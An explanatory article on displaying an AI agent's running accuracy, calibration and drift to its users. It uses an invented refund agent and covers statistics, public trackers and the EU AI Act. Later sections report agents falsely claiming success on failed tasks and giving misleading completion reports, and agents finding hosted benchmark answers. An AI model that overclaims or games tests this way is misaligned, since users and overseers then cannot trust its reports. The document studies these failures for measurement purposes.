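# Showing people an AI agent's running accuracy and confidence calibration

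## What does a performance display for an AI agent show?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps, using tools such as databases or payment systems, with little human direction. A performance display is a table, chart or screen with figures on how well an agent does its work, shown to the people who give it that work. The simplest figure is running accuracy, which is the share of tasks the agent has got right so far, or in a recent window, updated as outcomes arrive. Other displays concern the agent's confidence, which is the probability that its result on a particular task is right. A calibration plot compares that confidence with the actual outcomes.

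People want such figures because they cannot check everything. Someone who gives an agent hundreds of tasks has usually done so to save time, and checking a result can take nearly as long as doing the work. For each result, the person has to decide whether to accept it, check it, or do the task by hand. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a global study of over 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic. Participants' most common concern was unreliability, including the work of verifying what AI produces.

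In an invented example, a retailer uses an agent to settle refund claims. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and pays or refuses. It has settled 500 claims, 370 of them correctly, so its running accuracy is 74%. It got the other 130 wrong, for example by paying a refund the retailer did not owe or refusing one that was due. The agent has just settled claim 501, and the refunds manager has to decide whether to let the result stand.

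Every accuracy figure depends on outcome labels, which are judgments of whether the agent got a task right or wrong. Someone or something had to decide that 370 of the claims were right. For a refund, the label might come from a supervisor who reviews the file or a customer who complains.

The manager may have two other accuracy figures in mind besides the running one. Stated accuracy comes from earlier testing, and the vendor gives it to her before she starts using the agent. Observed accuracy is what she sees for herself while working with it. Either can differ from the 74%, because the vendor may have tested on easier claims than the shop receives, and the manager may mostly remember the cases that ended in a complaint.

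### One number for the agent, another for the task

Running accuracy is measured over many tasks, so it can't help the manager tell whether the agent is more likely to be right about claim 501 or claim 502. If she has only the 74% figure, her best guess is the same for every new claim, and she can only check all of them, none of them, or a random sample.

Confidence varies from claim to claim. If the agent gives 95% for one claim and 55% for the next, the manager can accept the first and open the file to check the second. But the figure comes from the agent, or from software built around it, and a wrong result can also get 95%, so she needs a reason to trust it. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and success rate, so that tasks given 80% are right 80% of the time. She can check calibration against the agent's record with a calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram,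 which graphs actual success rate against stated confidence. Some displays reduce the plot to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of tasks, weighted by group size.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless for sorting claims. An agent that attached 74% to every one of the 500 claims would be perfectly calibrated, but the manager couldn't tell which claims were more likely to be right. She also needs discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates the tasks the agent gets right from those it gets wrong. An agent can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If it gave 30% to every claim it got right and 20% to every claim it got wrong, it would discriminate perfectly but badly understate its own success. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore measure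 the two separately. In their account, poor calibration leads users to trust too much or to defer unnecessarily, while good discrimination lets them set a threshold above which they accept results.

They also point out that accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Suppose all 130 wrong refunds were for goods damaged in the post. The manager could take those claims back and leave the rest to the agent. If the 130 errors were spread across all types of claim, she could not do this, but the display would still show 74%. Accuracy also does not measure how serious each error is. A refund that is one euro short and a payment of thousands to a fraudster each count as one error.

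A performance display is meant to support appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's result when it is right and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong results, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. A manager who accepted all 500 refunds would have accepted 130 wrong ones, while a manager who rejected all 500 would have rejected 370 right ones. Both would have seen the same 74% accuracy, because running accuracy and calibration describe the agent's performance, not how a person relies on it.

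### Where the ideas come from

Reliability diagrams come from weather forecasting. One day's weather cannot show whether a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was right, so the test is to collect all the days that got a 70% forecast and count how many were wet. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier published a score for such forecasts, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The Brier score still appears on AI scorecards. Weather centres also publish records of their own performance. For example, ECMWF (2025), the European centre for medium-range forecasts, reports on its medium-range, sub-seasonal and seasonal forecasts.

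The case for showing people an automated system's record draws more on research on trust in automation, which developed around autopilots, ships and factories. Lee and See reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they observe that people rely on trust instead of supervision where direct observation is impractical, as it is for the refund manager.

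Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See call these failures misuse and disuse, older terms that correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance.

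The word "calibration" has a different meaning in their work, and the two are easy to confuse. For Lee and See, calibration is a property of the person: how closely someone's trust matches what the automation can do. They draw it as a diagonal line, with overtrust above and distrust below. A calibration plot for an agent has a diagonal too, but it compares the agent's confidence with the agent's success, and the user does not appear on it. A well-calibrated agent can have a user who trusts it far too much. (From here on, "calibration" refers to the agent's confidence.)

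Lee and See also explain why a good display may fail to change anything. In their model, information about the automation shapes a person's beliefs, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to reliance. A display acts at the start of that chain, and other factors intervene later. For example, an operator may trust the automation but not use it because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

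### Displays in public use

The most detailed public comparison of agents is Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, from the same group as Rabanser and colleagues. It covers 15 agents on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). τ-bench consists of customer-service tasks, and GAIA consists of more open-ended questions, many of which require browsing the web. The leaderboard lists each agent's accuracy, calibration and discrimination in separate columns, along with scores for consistency when repeating a task, robustness to faults and rewording, and safety.

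The separate columns matter because someone who chose on accuracy alone would pick an agent whose confidence gives almost no help in finding its errors. That agent, in third place, has the highest accuracy, 80.0%, but a discrimination score of only 0.54. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, a score of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The agent at the top of the table has an accuracy of 74.6%, close to the refund agent's, and a discrimination score of 0.75.

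The tracker also has a page for each agent. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page, for an older model, shows 42.3% accuracy on airline customer-service tasks, a calibration curve, and a chart of how often the agent expressed each level of confidence. The last chart is useful because a point on a calibration curve may be based on only a few tasks. Of all these displays, this page comes closest to showing the two figures the refund manager wants.

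The tracker shows stated accuracy from tests and omits live work. Princeton warns that an agent's scores can differ a good deal between the two benchmarks, so they may not carry over to a third kind of task. The newest entries include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which their makers have since replaced. Incorrect charges and refunds are the most common safety violation in the tracker's findings, which is directly relevant to the refund example.

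The group has also had to correct the tracker. Some agents had found websites that host the GAIA answers, and a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task on which an agent was not perfectly consistent. The researchers fixed both problems and described the fixes publicly. I'd count that in the display's favour, but earlier readers saw wrong numbers.

A public scorecard for a live AI forecaster ran into worse trouble. World Monitor is a service that publishes AI-generated forecasts of political and economic events, and its founder, Habib (2026), in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, described how it scores them. The design has much to recommend it:

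- It covers a rolling window of 180 days, and shows how many forecasts are still pending.
- A calibration table groups forecasts by probability. Each row gives the number of forecasts, the average prediction and the share of events that happened.
- It breaks scores down by subject, since skill at forecasting commodity prices need not extend to diplomacy.
- It counts the forecasts that World Monitor had to void because their wording was too vague to judge.

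In July 2026 the scorecard showed 124 resolved forecasts, of which 32 were scored and 92 were voided. In October an audit found that the scoring system had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decides them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some at a probability other than the one first published. World Monitor now calls the July figures unreliable, so they only illustrate what such a scorecard looks like. Nothing on the scorecard would have alerted a reader to the problem. It included the counts and the unflattering rows, but there were errors in the outcome labels and in the record of what the system had predicted.

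This display is also a poor guide to an AI model's own certainty. According to World Monitor, fixed rules set the percentage, sometimes blended with a prediction-market price, and no language model chooses it. The percentage is also the chance that an event will happen, which is not quite what confidence means for an agent. A 5% forecast is good if the event never happens, but an agent that gives 5% for its own refund decision rates that decision as probably wrong.

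Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, by contrast puts forecasting skill on a single scale. Its chart uses data from ForecastBench, a benchmark that adds new questions and outcomes every night and compares AI systems with expert human forecasters. The default score runs from 0 to 100%, where 100% is perfect and 50% is what an uninformed guess would earn. The score is easy to read, but people can easily mistake it for the share of forecasts that came true. A score of 60% means only that the system did somewhat better than guessing. A single score of this kind also cannot show whether a weak forecaster was overconfident or vague.

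### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require providers to tell deployers how accurate an AI system is, but only if the system is "high-risk". The provider is broadly the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit.

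The instructions for use of such a system must state the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and the metrics used to measure it. They must also state any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026. Where appropriate, they must cover performance for particular groups of people, and where applicable, they must include information to help deployers interpret the system's output. The European Commission's *Article 15* page repeats the duty to declare accuracy and adds that high-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Recitals explain the law's purpose, and the one on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page urges providers to communicate these figures clearly and without misleading statements.

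All of this concerns stated accuracy. None of the articles mentions confidence or calibration by name, and none prescribes a running figure. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, on human oversight, comes closest to supporting one. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, monitor its operation, notice unexpected performance and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. A running accuracy display would be one way to support that monitoring, though the law leaves the choice of method open.

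These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these later dates in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards, and notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some hiring tools may be used for years without any declared accuracy.

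The retailer's refund agent probably falls outside these rules, because neither the Commission's overview nor Legal 500 lists refund handling as a high-risk area. Its manager would then get a performance display only if the vendor or the retailer decided to build one.

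## How is running accuracy computed, and how much does it tell?

Software computes running accuracy by scoring each finished task 1 if its outcome label marks it right and 0 if wrong, then averaging the scores. The three common ways to average differ in how much weight they give old tasks. Below, y_t is the score of task t, and the labels are assumed to be correct, though in practice they sometimes aren't.

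### Three averages

The cumulative average gives every task the same weight:

A_t = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_t) / t

For the refund agent this is 370/500, or 74%. The figure is steady but reacts slowly. Suppose the agent got only 31 of its last 50 claims right (62%). Before that stretch it had 339 of 450 right (75.3%), so the 50 poor results lowered the cumulative figure by only 1.3 points. After 5,000 claims at 74%, a stretch like that would lower it by about a tenth of a point.

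A sliding window averages only the last w tasks:

A_t = (y_(t−w+1) + … + y_t) / w

With a window of 50 tasks (w = 50), the refunds manager sees 62%. A claim counts fully for 50 tasks and then drops out, so the figure can rise because an old error has left the window. Some displays define the window by time instead, such as World Monitor's 180 days, so the number of tasks in it depends on how busy the period was.

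The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) lets old tasks fade gradually:

A_t = λy_t + (1 − λ)A_(t−1)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older claims lose weight. At λ = 0.05, the newest claim has a weight of 5%, the one before it 4.75%, and so on. The software only has to store the previous average.

An EWMA has no fixed number of tasks in it, but it has an effective sample size, which is the number of tasks in an equally noisy plain average. If an agent's true accuracy is p, the average of n independent outcomes has a variance of p(1−p)/n. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of methods for detecting change in a data stream, gives the variance of an EWMA that has run for a while as p(1−p) × λ/(2−λ). The two variances are equal when n = (2−λ)/λ. The effective sample size is 39 tasks at λ = 0.05 and nine at λ = 0.2, which the review reports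 as a suggested setting.

A smaller sample gives a noisier figure, and a larger one takes longer to register a change. For an agent with a true accuracy of 74%, the trade looks like this:

| Average | Effective sample | Typical chance error (one standard error) | Tasks until half of a sudden change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA, λ = 0.2 | 9 | 15 points | 3 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.05 | 39 | 7 points | 14 |
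| Window of 50 | 50 | 6 points | 25 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.01 | 199 | 3 points | 69 |
| Cumulative, after 500 tasks | 500 | 2 points | 500 |

The right window length depends mostly on volume. A retailer with 500 claims a day can use a long window and still detect a drop in accuracy within a day. With ten claims a week, a window of 50 covers more than a month.

### How much can 31 out of 50 show?

The fall from 74% to 62% may be due to chance, because 50 claims are a small sample. A confidence interval gives a range of true accuracies compatible with the data. ("Confidence" here is a statistical term, unrelated to the confidence an agent states for a task.) A method for 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

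For data that are only right or wrong, the Wilson interval is a good default. With an observed share p, n tasks and z = 1.96 for 95%, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) writes it as:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 31 correct out of 50, the interval runs from about 48% to 74.1%, so the agent's long-run accuracy of 74% lies just inside it. The interval barely excludes chance, if at all.

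The textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), fails on short records. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions per test, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. It also has zero width when a model gets everything right. An agent with 20 correct claims out of 20 would get an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reached a similar result on synthetic and real test data, and its software uses Wilson for right-or-wrong outcomes.

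Comparing the window with 74% slightly understates the drop, since the 74% includes the same 50 claims. It is better to compare the window with the 339 of 450 that came before. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents before and after a change, compares two pass rates with either Fisher's exact test or a z-test. On the refund figures, these tests give a probability between 2% and 4% that an unchanged agent would show so large a drop, which is below the usual 5% threshold. *AgentAssay* also requires the drop to exceed a minimum size that matters in practice, and 13 points would presumably qualify.

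But people probably single out the last 50 claims because they look bad. An agent whose true accuracy stays at 74% will get 31 or fewer right in about 4% of all blocks of 50. Among the ten such blocks in 500 claims, the chance that at least one is this poor is about one in three.

The calculations above also treat the claims as independent. If 20 of the 50 claims concern one recalled kettle and the agent misreads the recall notice, the result is closer to one error than to 20. In the *Level-k* experiments, many trials shared a prompt and a game. When the researchers resampled whole groups of related trials instead of single trials, their intervals for individual models became about four times as wide.

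Marginlab, which publicly tracks coding agents, runs Anthropic's Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a day's result must change by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for a week's 350 runs and 2.3 points for 1,400 runs. The refund agent's 12-point fall would therefore not be statistically significant in a single day's results on that tracker.

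### The same fall without any change in the agent

Accuracy can fall by clearly more than chance would explain without the agent getting worse, because the mix of claims can change. Suppose the agent settles 90% of easy claims and 50% of hard ones correctly, and 40% of claims are hard. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. After Christmas, more customers claim for damaged gifts without a receipt, and the hard share rises to 70%. If the agent is as accurate as before on each kind of claim, its overall accuracy falls to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%.

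| | Easy claims | Hard claims | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy | 90% | 50% | |
| Share of claims before | 60% | 40% | 74% |
| Share of claims after | 30% | 70% | 62% |

The agent does as well on each type as before, so replacing it or returning to an earlier version would fix nothing. A shift in the mix can also hide a real decline. If the agent slipped to 80% on easy claims and 40% on hard ones while the share of hard claims fell to 15%, the display would still show 74%.

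The mix of cases also affects the accuracy of simpler systems. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) kept a classifier fixed and varied the proportions of its two classes. The error rate changed linearly with the proportions, and whether a given shift raised or lowered it depended on the mix the classifier was built for. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), on monitoring credit models, cites work showing that the mix of cases can change measures of discrimination too.

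A breakdown by task type separates the two explanations. If both rows hold steady while the total falls, the mix has changed. If one row falls, the manager knows which type of claim to investigate. She can also combine the rows with fixed weights, for example always 60% easy and 40% hard, as epidemiologists do when they compare death rates between populations of different ages. That weighted figure would have stayed at 74% after Christmas. The retailer has to sort claims by something it knows before the agent handles them, such as the type of product or the lack of a receipt. The breakdown would be circular if staff called a claim "hard" because the agent got it wrong.

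Scoring easy and hard claims separately leaves a smaller sample of each. Suppose that in its last 50 claims, the agent got 14 of 15 easy ones and 17 of 35 hard ones right. The Wilson intervals are 70% to 99% for easy claims and 33% to 64% for hard ones. Both intervals are compatible with an unchanged agent, but also with one that has lost more than ten points on each type. Bowyer and colleagues make the same point about large AI benchmarks. They say evaluators should treat the sub-tasks separately, which often leaves too little data in each for the textbook interval.

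Estimating an accuracy near 74% to within five percentage points takes about 300 claims. Estimating it separately for six claim types of similar difficulty takes about 300 claims of each type. When the screen shows many rows, at least one will usually look bad by chance. A record of 500 claims can probably support only two or three broad types.

### Looking every day

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. A manager who checks a dashboard every morning risks a false alarm each time. Statisticians ran into this problem in clinical trials, where doctors wanted to check results before the trial ended. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts a calculation by McPherson that ten unadjusted tests on accumulating data raise the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%.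 To hold the overall rate at 5%, each of the ten tests has to use a threshold of about 1%, which the refund agent's drop, at 2% to 4%, would not meet.

McPherson's correction works if people plan the number of looks beforehand, but people can keep checking a dashboard indefinitely. If someone checks an ordinary confidence interval for long enough, it will eventually exclude the true accuracy, even if that accuracy hasn't changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated streams of outcomes with a true rate of 60% and computed a lower bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong about that often when they checked it once, but when they checked it continuously over 1,000 outcomes, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

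Confidence sequences solve this. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define them as a series of intervals, one after each new observation, with at least a 95% probability that they all contain the true value. The manager can then look as often as she likes and act whenever she likes, and the guarantee still holds. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but Howard and colleagues found that theirs stayed less than twice as wide over a very large range of sample sizes.

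Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, give a recipe that is short enough to carry out in a spreadsheet. For a stream of right and wrong results it goes like this:

1. Start with a flat curve, of height 1, over all possible accuracies from 0 to 1.
2. After S right results and F wrong ones, update the curve by Bayes' rule. Its height at accuracy θ becomes θ^S(1−θ)^F, divided by a constant that keeps the area under the curve at 1.
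3. Keep every θ at which the starting height divided by the new height is less than 20. Since the starting height is 1, this means keeping every θ at which the new curve is higher than 0.05.

The number 20 is 1 divided by the accepted error rate of 5%. At the true accuracy, the ratio in the third step behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current value. The chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times it is updated. So there is at least a 95% chance that the true accuracy stays inside the interval at every look.

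For the refund agent's full record, the recipe gives a range of about 67% to 80%, compared with 70% to 78% for the Wilson interval. If the manager had started a new sequence at claim 451, its range after 31 right out of 50 would be about 40% to 81%, so the manager could not conclude from it that the agent has changed.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas designed their method for random draws from a finite set of items, and it also suits an audit of last month's refunds. In their example, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and 61 draws are enough to conclude that most are green. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies confidence sequences to benchmark tests, so that an evaluator can check the result after each question and stop once the estimate is accurate enough.

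### Detecting a change

The recipe above assumes that accuracy is constant. If it changes halfway, the interval settles around a blend of old and new. A drift detector is a program that watches the stream of outcomes and raises an alarm when the recent ones no longer fit the earlier ones. A well-known example is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed so that nobody has to guess the right window length. In its basic form, it works as follows:

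1. Add the newest outcome to the window, which now holds n outcomes.
2. Cut the window at every possible point into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁, and compute the accuracy of each part.
3. For each cut, work out how large a difference chance could plausibly produce: ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where m = n₀n₁/(n₀+n₁) and δ is the accepted rate of false alarms.
4. If the two accuracies differ by more than ε at any cut, report a change and drop the oldest outcomes. Repeat until no cut exceeds its ε.

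The window grows while accuracy is stable, which makes the estimate more precise, and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà proved bounds on how often the method raises false alarms and how often it misses real changes.

Those guarantees make ADWIN slow on a record as short as the retailer's. At the cut before the last 50 claims, with δ = 5%, ε is 34 percentage points. The actual difference is 13, so ADWIN does not signal a change. If the agent's accuracy really had dropped to 62% and stayed there, the difference would exceed ε only after roughly 1,300 claims at the new level. ADWIN would detect a drop to 30% much sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds the same pattern for another kind of detector, which has a shorter expected delay when the increase in error is larger.

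A simpler method, the EWMA control chart, raises an alarm when the smoothed error rate exceeds its normal level by a set number of standard deviations. With λ = 0.05, a normal error rate of 25% and a limit of three standard deviations, the chart would raise an alarm when the refund agent's smoothed accuracy fell below about 55%. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) adapts these charts to a classifier's errors while controlling the rate of false alarms.

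Some changes do no harm, and an alarm for each of them would waste the manager's time, so Podkopaev and Ramdas build in a tolerance. Their method computes an upper bound on the error rate in testing and a confidence sequence for the error rate in use. It raises an alarm only when the lower end of the sequence exceeds the upper bound by more than, say, five percentage points. It also works when outcome labels arrive late or in batches. In one test, they gave distorted images to a network that read handwritten digits. Only shifting the digits within the image, which looks to a person like the mildest of the distortions they tried, did consistent harm.

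Detectors that track something other than success catch more failures but also raise many more false alarms. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) compared the two approaches on programs doing tasks such as playing the video game Seaquest. Alarms based on general statistics of a run went off in 94% of the cases where a program was failing and 71% of the cases where it was still working. Alarms based on the success count alone went off in 65% and 10% of those cases, respectively. A manager who has few claims and waits a long time for labels could still use the general statistics as a prompt to look at some files.

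None of the detectors that monitor overall accuracy can distinguish a worse agent from harder claims. After the Christmas rush, all of them would eventually raise an alarm, and accuracy would in fact have changed. Running a separate detector on each claim type avoids this problem, but each detector then has a smaller sample, as described above.

### When to restart the count

A record describes the agent that produced it. When the vendor replaces the model, the 500 old claims belong to a different agent, even if the name stays the same. Smaller changes can matter too. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around its models: it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Customers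 who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction about length had caused a 3% drop. A running average would be very unlikely to reveal a drop that small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop from 74%, the refunds manager would need about 3,500 claims before the change and 3,500 after it. For a 12-point drop, she would need about 230 before and 230 after.

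It takes much less work to run the old and new versions on the same set of past claims, with payments switched off. The task mix is then identical, and differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Scoring each of the agent's steps separately also helps. *AgentEval* (2026), a system that does this, reports that scoring only the final result takes four times as many test cases for the same statistical power. In its pilot, the system flagged a drop in quality at a customer-service agent's account-lookup step after someone had rewritten a prompt template, and the team restored the old template within hours. Of the pilot's 23 alarms, eight were genuine, 12 were borderline and three were false.

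The retailer should restart the count when a change could plausibly alter the agent's decisions, such as a new model, rewritten instructions or different tools. It should also restart when it changes its refund policy, because that changes which decisions count as right. It should not restart because claims get harder, since the old results for each claim type still hold, or because the agent has a bad week. If an alarm has no known cause, the retailer should look for one. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists possible responses to an alarm, including human review, a fallback system and suspending a feature. Xie also argues that after a real break, old guarantees about calibration may have to lapse until there is enough new data to rebuild them.

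Restarting the record for a new version leaves few claims to judge it by. If the new version gets 15 of its first 20 claims right, the Wilson interval runs from 53% to 89%. A vendor that updates its agent every week might never build up a useful record. One compromise is to keep the old record but give it less weight, for example by counting the 500 old claims as 50, with 37 right. If the new version then gets only 10 of its first 20 right, the display shows 47 out of 70, or 67%, instead of 50%. How much weight to give the old record is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, and running the new version on past claims can inform it.

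Whatever the rule, the display should keep the old figures, with the date and version number next to them. Otherwise a vendor could clear a poor record by issuing an update.

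## Who decides whether the agent was right?

The refund agent's 74% accuracy and its calibration plot both require correct outcome labels for all 500 claims, which a real retailer usually wouldn't have. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) lists missing labels as one of the practical constraints on deployed agents. The displayed accuracy for the same 500 claims could be anywhere from 67% to 87%, depending on where the labels come from and which claims are included.

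### Tests and reviewers

An automatic test is a program that checks the results of the agent's work, such as changed files or the final state of a database. It usually gives a label within minutes. A test can be too strict and reject sound work that differs from the solution its writer had in mind, or too loose and accept incomplete work.

Most of the evidence comes from programming. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, are broken. Some tests are too strict or too loose, and some instructions omit or misstate what the tests require. The company Datacurve had an AI model judge solutions to 30 of the benchmark's tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests had rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Unfair rejections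 were rarer in *SWE-Duel* (2026), a contest between coding agents. Two researchers checked 50 failed repairs by hand and found that three were valid.

Audits of an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, disagree even more. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of 138 tasks, but OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked software maintainers to review failed solutions to 27 problems, and they found a valid solution to only one. Both results can be true, because an overly strict test still gives the right verdict when the solution it rejects is bad anyway.

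Customer-service tests are closer to the refund case, and their main fault is that they are too lenient. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They took the correct sequence of actions and removed one step or slightly changed one value. On 33 tasks, the test accepted at least one of these faulty versions. On 23 others, an agent that did nothing got full marks, because the correct outcome left the database unchanged and the test checked nothing else. A refund that the agent should refuse poses the same problem, because no money moves whether the agent applied the policy or crashed.

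Human review takes longer, from minutes to days, and reviewers disagree with each other. In Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues' *AgentRewardBench* (2025), two experts who labelled the same web-agent runs agreed on 89.3% of them. Maintainers in METR's study judged more subjective work, and would have merged only 68% of a set of human-written code changes that the projects had merged years before.

A reviewer's decision to accept or reject an agent's work also doesn't always show whether the agent was right. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 code changes submitted by agents and concluded that the decision alone is a poor measure of the agent. Some rejections had to do with the project's workflow, and some changes were accepted only after people had repaired them. Similarly, when a supervisor overturns an agent's refusal just to keep a loyal customer happy, the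 reversal doesn't show that the agent made an error.

### Complaints and later repairs

People discover some errors only after the work is in use. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked 4,505 code changes by agents for 30 days after developers merged them. In 22.9% of cases, a later fix touched the same files. When human annotators and an AI grader checked whether the fix corrected the agent's own change, the share fell to 4.5%. The error rate depends heavily on what counts as a correction. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes a study in which lines written by agents disappeared about as fast as lines written by people, but needed corrections about 1.5 times as often.

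Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that half of the 30-day fixes came in the first week. A similar delay would make the retailer's newest results look too good if it counted every claim as right until a customer complained. Suppose every wrong decision led to a complaint within a month, and half of those complaints came within a week. A week-old batch of claims with a true accuracy of 74% would then appear 87% accurate. In practice, some errors would never surface, since a customer who received too much money has little reason to complain.

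### AI graders and the agent's own report

A second AI model can read the record of a run and label it within seconds. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of model and grading method on 931 runs by phone agents. Accuracy against human labels ranged from 76% to 91%. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, so the best graders did about as well as a person. In the hardest cases, one grading model mostly marked failed runs as successes, while another mostly did the reverse, so changing the grader could change the displayed accuracy even if the agent stayed the same.

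Results on websites were worse. Lù and colleagues tested 12 graders built on older models, and at least 30% of the runs each one passed had actually failed. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks were right more often when they passed a run, but they passed only 55.9% of the successful runs.

Graders have particular trouble when an agent wrongly reports that it has finished. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) had five models try to tell such runs from real successes on τ²-bench. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success.

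A grader's accuracy also depends on what it sees. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. A grader that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs whose faults left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs equally often. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it separated the faulty runs from the fault-free ones perfectly. Narrow questions help too. In small samples, *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) found that a model and a person agreed closely on whether an agent had reached specific subgoals.

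The agent's own report is the easiest label to get and arrives as soon as the agent finishes, but it is also the least reliable. Advani found that agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. If the refund agent claimed success at a similar rate in its 130 errors, and reported all its successes, a display built on its reports would show 86% accuracy. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the share of false claims was only 3%.

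In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) includes a case much like a refund, in which an agent submitted a product return on a shopping site, received a forged success message, and declared the job done without checking the order status. The researchers had altered the sites to make the tasks harder, so their failure rates are higher than a retailer should expect.

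### Checking only the doubtful claims

Suppose the refunds team reviews only claims with confidence below 90%. This is a sensible use of its time, but only the 300 claims the agent was least sure about get labels. The agent was right on 200 of these, so the display shows 67% accuracy. The top group in the calibration plot disappears because none of the 200 claims with 95% confidence has a label.

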